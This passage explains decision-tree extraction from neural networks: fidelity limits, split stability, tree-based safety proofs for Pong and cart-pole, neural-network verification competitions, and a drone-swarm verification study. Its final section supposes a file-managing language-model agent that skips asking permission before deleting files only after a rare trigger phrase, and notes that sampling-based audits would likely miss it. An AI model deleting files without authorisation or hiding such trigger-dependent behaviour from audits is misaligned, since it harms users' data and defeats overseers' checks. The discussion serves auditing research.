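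They also extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Seven of the trees tested gender, at the fourth or fifth level. In those seven forests, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. Five of the seven trees also showed that the difference most affected students with low grades in another class. The other three forests, whose trees never tested gender, still had differences of 0.11 to 0.32 points. A gender test in the tree was therefore a good reason to examine the forest, but not finding one didn't rule out a difference between the forest's predictions for male and female students.

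In another example, some neural networks that identified the origin of wines scored at least 0.955 out of 1, while others scored at most 0.741. Trees extracted from the weak networks almost always tested the wine's chloride content near the root, but none of the trees from the strong networks did. A seven-node tree extracted from a control policy for cart-pole pushed right only if the pole's angle was at least −0.071 and its angular velocity at least −0.286. This rule treats left and right differently, a bias that Bastani and colleagues attributed to training after watching a simulation. The cart first moved left during training and so rarely reached states where it was moving right.

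In the gender example, they used the tree only to decide what to measure. They then measured the differences on the forests themselves, so the conclusion didn't depend on the tree being accurate.

### Equal results for different reasons

A tree can match a network's return without choosing the same actions, and it can choose the same actions for different reasons. The power-grid policies of Dmitruka and Freivalds show both. Their tree earned more than the network but chose the network's most probable action in only 78.3% of test states. A random forest trained on the same data agreed with the network in just 63.3% of states, yet its mean reward was almost identical to the tree's (5,581 against 5,584).

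To compare the reasons behind each policy's decisions, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much this affected each policy. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, whereas the tree depended mainly on how equipment was connected inside the substations. The tree's most important feature was the connection of one element. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would therefore probably look at the wrong measurements. Dmitruka and Freivalds cautioned that shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

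A tree can have perfect fidelity on a sample and still use different criteria from the network. Suppose a bank's network approves only applicants who earn more than $50,000, and in the sample those applicants are also the only ones with premium accounts. A tree that tests only for the account would agree with the network on every example. A rejected applicant who reads the tree might open a premium account and apply again, but the network would reject them again because their income is still too low.

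High fidelity can also mean very little if the network usually gives the same output. If the network takes one action in 95% of states, a single-leaf tree that always chooses that action has a fidelity of 95%.

### What a fidelity figure leaves out

For a policy, small disagreements add up over an episode. If the tree and the network agree with probability f at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree for T steps in a row with probability fᵀ.

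| Fidelity per step | Average disagreements in 100 steps | Chance of full agreement over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90.5% |

In practice, disagreements tend to cluster. With a fidelity of 95% per step, the tree and the network could agree completely in 95% of episodes if all their disagreements fell in the other 5%. As in behavioural cloning, the first disagreement can also lead to states where the measured fidelity doesn't apply. The tree can achieve a good return without full agreement, but a claim about what the network will do over a whole episode requires it.

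Rare states barely affect fidelity. If an emergency occurs in one state out of 10,000, a test on 20,000 states contains about two emergencies. A tree that gets every emergency wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of fidelity, even if each mistake would be fatal.

Fidelity also depends on which states are used to test it. Dmitruka and Freivalds used only states with a heavily loaded power line, so their data don't show whether the tree matches the network when no line is heavily loaded. A bank that measures fidelity on last year's applicants has the same problem if a recession changes who applies.

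### Different trees from the same network

Suppose a network approves every applicant with a steady income or a guarantor. One tree tests income first and another tests for a guarantor first, and both agree with the network on every possible input. If an applicant has both, the approval follows from income in the first tree and from the guarantor in the second. More data can't show which explanation is right, because the network's outputs fit both trees equally well.

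More often, one split is only slightly better than another, and the choice between them depends on the random examples used for the extraction. Zhou and colleagues reduced this dependence by generating examples until the same split would probably be chosen again if the extraction were repeated.

At each node, their method compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the probability p that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse the order. If p is above the acceptable level α, the method increases the sample from n to about

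n × (z(α)/z(p))²,

where z(α) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability α. Suppose 1,000 examples leave a 20% chance of a different choice and the acceptable level is 5%. The required number is then 1,000 × (1.645/0.842)², or about 3,800. If the better split's advantage were ten times smaller, the method would need 100 times as many examples.

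With more than two candidates, the method adds up the rivals' probabilities, which gives an upper limit on the chance of a different choice. When two splits are almost equally good, the required sample can become very large, so the program stops at a set maximum and picks the split that is ahead. Zhou and colleagues concluded that many published trees may depend more on the examples used to extract them than on the teacher's structure.

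They also asked how deep an explanatory tree should go. For random forests, they could estimate how much each prediction would vary with new training data. They used this to test whether the forest's outputs within a leaf differed by more than chance would explain. In their experiments, forests generally contained more real structure than a single tree of ordinary depth could capture.

A stable tree is still only a summary of the network's outputs. Boix-Adserà's method gives better evidence about why the network produces those outputs, because it examines the network's internal activations. However, he tested it only on networks trained to compute artificial trees.

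### Proving that a tree policy is safe

When the tree itself chooses the actions, its relation to the network matters much less, and a program can try to prove that the tree behaves safely. Bastani and colleagues began with robustness in the VIPER paper. A policy is ε-robust in a state if changing each feature by up to ε, in any combination, never changes the action.

For a tree, a program can find the largest such ε by checking one leaf at a time. Suppose a policy moves a paddle to catch a ball. The ball is at position 12, the paddle is at 10, and the tree moves the paddle right.

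| Conditions for the leaf | Action | Change in ball position needed | Change in paddle position needed | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at most 9 | Left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ball above 9 and at most 15, paddle above 11.5 | Stay | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ball above 15, paddle above 14 | Stay | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The program can ignore all the leaves that also move the paddle right. The smallest number in the last column is 1.5, so the action stays the same as long as neither position changes by more than 1.5. For the 769-node Pong tree, the program has to check at most 385 leaves. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the limit was between 0.5 and 2.8 in the five states tested. Checking the much larger tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds.

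Robustness doesn't show that an action is good. A policy that always moves the paddle right is perfectly robust but soon loses. To prove that a policy never loses, Bastani and colleagues needed exact rules for how the ball moves. They didn't have these for Atari Pong, so they used a simplified game in which the ball bounces off three walls and the player guards the fourth side.

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it takes at most 40 steps to travel from top to bottom and back.

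1. Assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen.
2. For each leaf of the tree, write down the conditions for reaching it and the linear equations that give the next state.
3. Repeat these conditions and equations for 40 steps.
4. Use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a start from which the ball doesn't return to the upper half in time.
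5. If no such start exists, the ball always returns. The same argument then applies again from its new position, so the policy never loses.

The tree had earned the full return in ordinary tests, but the solver, Z3, found a starting position from which it lost. When the ball began near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs. In one, they added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the faulty region. In the other, they lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine. With either change, the solver proved that the policy never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

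The original network didn't lose from the starting state that defeated the tree, so copying had introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network lost from some other starting state. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't show this either, because it depends on the actions in the tree's leaves, and the network may act differently.

For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the system settles towards its target instead of merely staying within bounds. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both had earned the full return. They could prove stability only for a tree extracted from a conventional controller, using a closer approximation of the physics.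 The proof covered any start in which all four variables were within 0.03 of the target.

### Checking the network directly

A proof about the network itself would not depend on how accurately the tree copies it. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared their robustness calculation for the tree with Reluplex, then a leading program for verifying neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five Pong states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It also located the robustness limit only to within 0.1, while the tree calculation was accurate to 0.00001.

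For this comparison, Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the same seven numbers that the tree received. The tree's teacher, which took images as input, was not tested. The timings therefore compare how long it takes to check two kinds of policy, and don't show whether the teacher was robust.

Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Many of them calculate bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take the small loan network from earlier, with income I and debt D in tens of thousands of dollars:

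score = relu(I − D) − 2 × relu(D − 2) − 1.

Suppose income is between 2 and 3 and debt is between 2.5 and 3. Then I − D is at most 0.5, so the first term is at most 0.5. D − 2 is at least 0.5, so the second term subtracts at least 1. The score is therefore at most 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, which proves that the network refuses every applicant in this range.

In larger networks, such bounds are often too loose to settle the question. The verifier can then split the inputs according to whether a hidden unit is active and compute tighter bounds for each part. The same kind of split turns a network into an equivalent tree, but the verifier has to make only the splits that help settle the question.

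An annual competition compares these programs. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 ranking lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting, runs on graphics processors and can handle convolutional networks and transformers. The problem sets included image classifiers such as VGG-16 and a vision transformer, which are far larger than the networks in the Pong comparison.

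The 2018 timings are therefore a poor guide to the advantage trees have today. A fair comparison would require running a current verifier on the small Pong network. Still, Ladner and colleagues describe network verification as an open problem, and a typical question in the competition concerns only small changes to one image.

Their rules also show a practical limit of such proofs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, so different software can give different results for inputs very close to a boundary. An axis-aligned tree only compares inputs with thresholds, which leaves much less room for rounding errors in the policy itself.

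Proofs about a whole episode are harder because the network acts many times. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a question about several applications of the same network. The difficulty grows quickly with the length of the episode. Chang and colleagues checked whether a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit would reach the top of the hill. When they encoded all the steps in one problem, the check took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for episodes longer than 38 steps. For an equivalent tree with three leaves, it took that long for episodes longer than 64 steps.

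They handled 200 steps by estimating the reachable states one or two steps at a time, though these estimates can be too conservative. Their trees give exactly the same outputs as the networks, so a proof about a tree also holds for its network, apart from rounding. Someone can therefore verify the tree and deploy the network, which an approximate tree like VIPER's doesn't allow.

### A verified model of a drone swarm

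In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied the approximate approach to drones that exchange messages. A simulated team had up to 200 steps to reach three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal copied each drone's network into a tree and translated the trees into input for PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems.

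With five drones, trees of depth 15 had about 1,800 leaves each and an average fidelity of 97.9%. Fidelity was 78.2% when the trees used only the raw observations, without the 50 features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With those features, increasing the depth to 20 raised fidelity from 97.9% to 98.3% but more than doubled the number of leaves. Nobody could easily read trees this large, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people inspect smaller parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

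They specified 18 properties, each with a required probability, and found that the system met 16, including all five safety properties. These are some of the results for five drones. The estimates for the original networks come from 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Property | Requirement | Verified model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drones keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
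| The team reaches all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The verified probabilities apply to a model built from the trees, and this model differs from both the trees and the networks. In the model, a drone takes a random action instead of the tree's with a probability that depends on how often the leaf was wrong in tests. When PRISM analyses two drones, it also replaces the others with a statistical summary of how they behaved in 1,000 episodes. The results assume that the drones start at random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal note that other starting positions could be less safe.

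They derived a limit on how much worse the networks could be than the trees. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of states, the network's probability of failure over H steps is at most

the tree's probability + H × ε.

With ε at 0.021 and H at 200, the upper limit is about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Given the tree's 0.3%, guaranteeing at most 1% for the network would require fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

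The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulation, which could have been run without any trees. The trees and networks had encouragingly similar collision rates. Only 7% of their disagreements happened when drones were near each other, which helps explain the similarity.

One of the paper's safety margins is also smaller than Farooq and Iqbal claim. To set an upper limit on the chance of any collision among seven drones, they added up the chances for all 21 pairs, which gave 0.41%. They estimated that each pair's figure could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total, and wrote that the result would still be well below 1%. But 0.41% plus 1.68 points is about 2.1%, so the worst case would not meet the requirement.

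### Policies that act on images or text

The robustness results for Pong are for a tree whose inputs are numbers describing the ball and the paddle, not the images on the screen. If the software that extracts these numbers gets the ball's position wrong, the tree may respond correctly to the reported position rather than the real one. A tree whose inputs are concepts that a network has learned to recognise has the same weakness.

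Language models are also harder to copy because they can give so many different replies. An ordinary classification tree has one fixed output per leaf, so a tree with a million leaves can give at most a million different replies. The tree could instead predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but even with a fidelity of 99.9% per token, it would reproduce a 1,000-token reply exactly only about 37% of the time if errors were independent. Fidelity is also harder to define, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words.

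Bastani, Kohler, Ringer and their colleagues studied extraction in games, simple control tasks and simulated robots, but did not try to copy the whole policy of a language-model agent. Boix-Adserà suggested extracting other kinds of simple model that fit networks' internal computations better.

A tree might still describe one narrow decision. Suppose researchers want to know when a language-model agent that manages files asks for permission before deleting one. They could vary whether the file has a backup, whether the user requested the deletion and whether the file belongs to someone else, then fit a tree to the agent's choices. They could test each rule by changing one condition in new prompts. The tree would cover only this decision and the kinds of prompt they tried, but its features would have clear meanings because the researchers had set them.

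Such a tree could easily miss unusual behaviour. If the agent skips the request for permission only after a phrase that occurs in one prompt out of a million, a random sample of 20,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of containing it. Even if the phrase did appear, the tree couldn't test for it unless someone had thought to include it as a feature.
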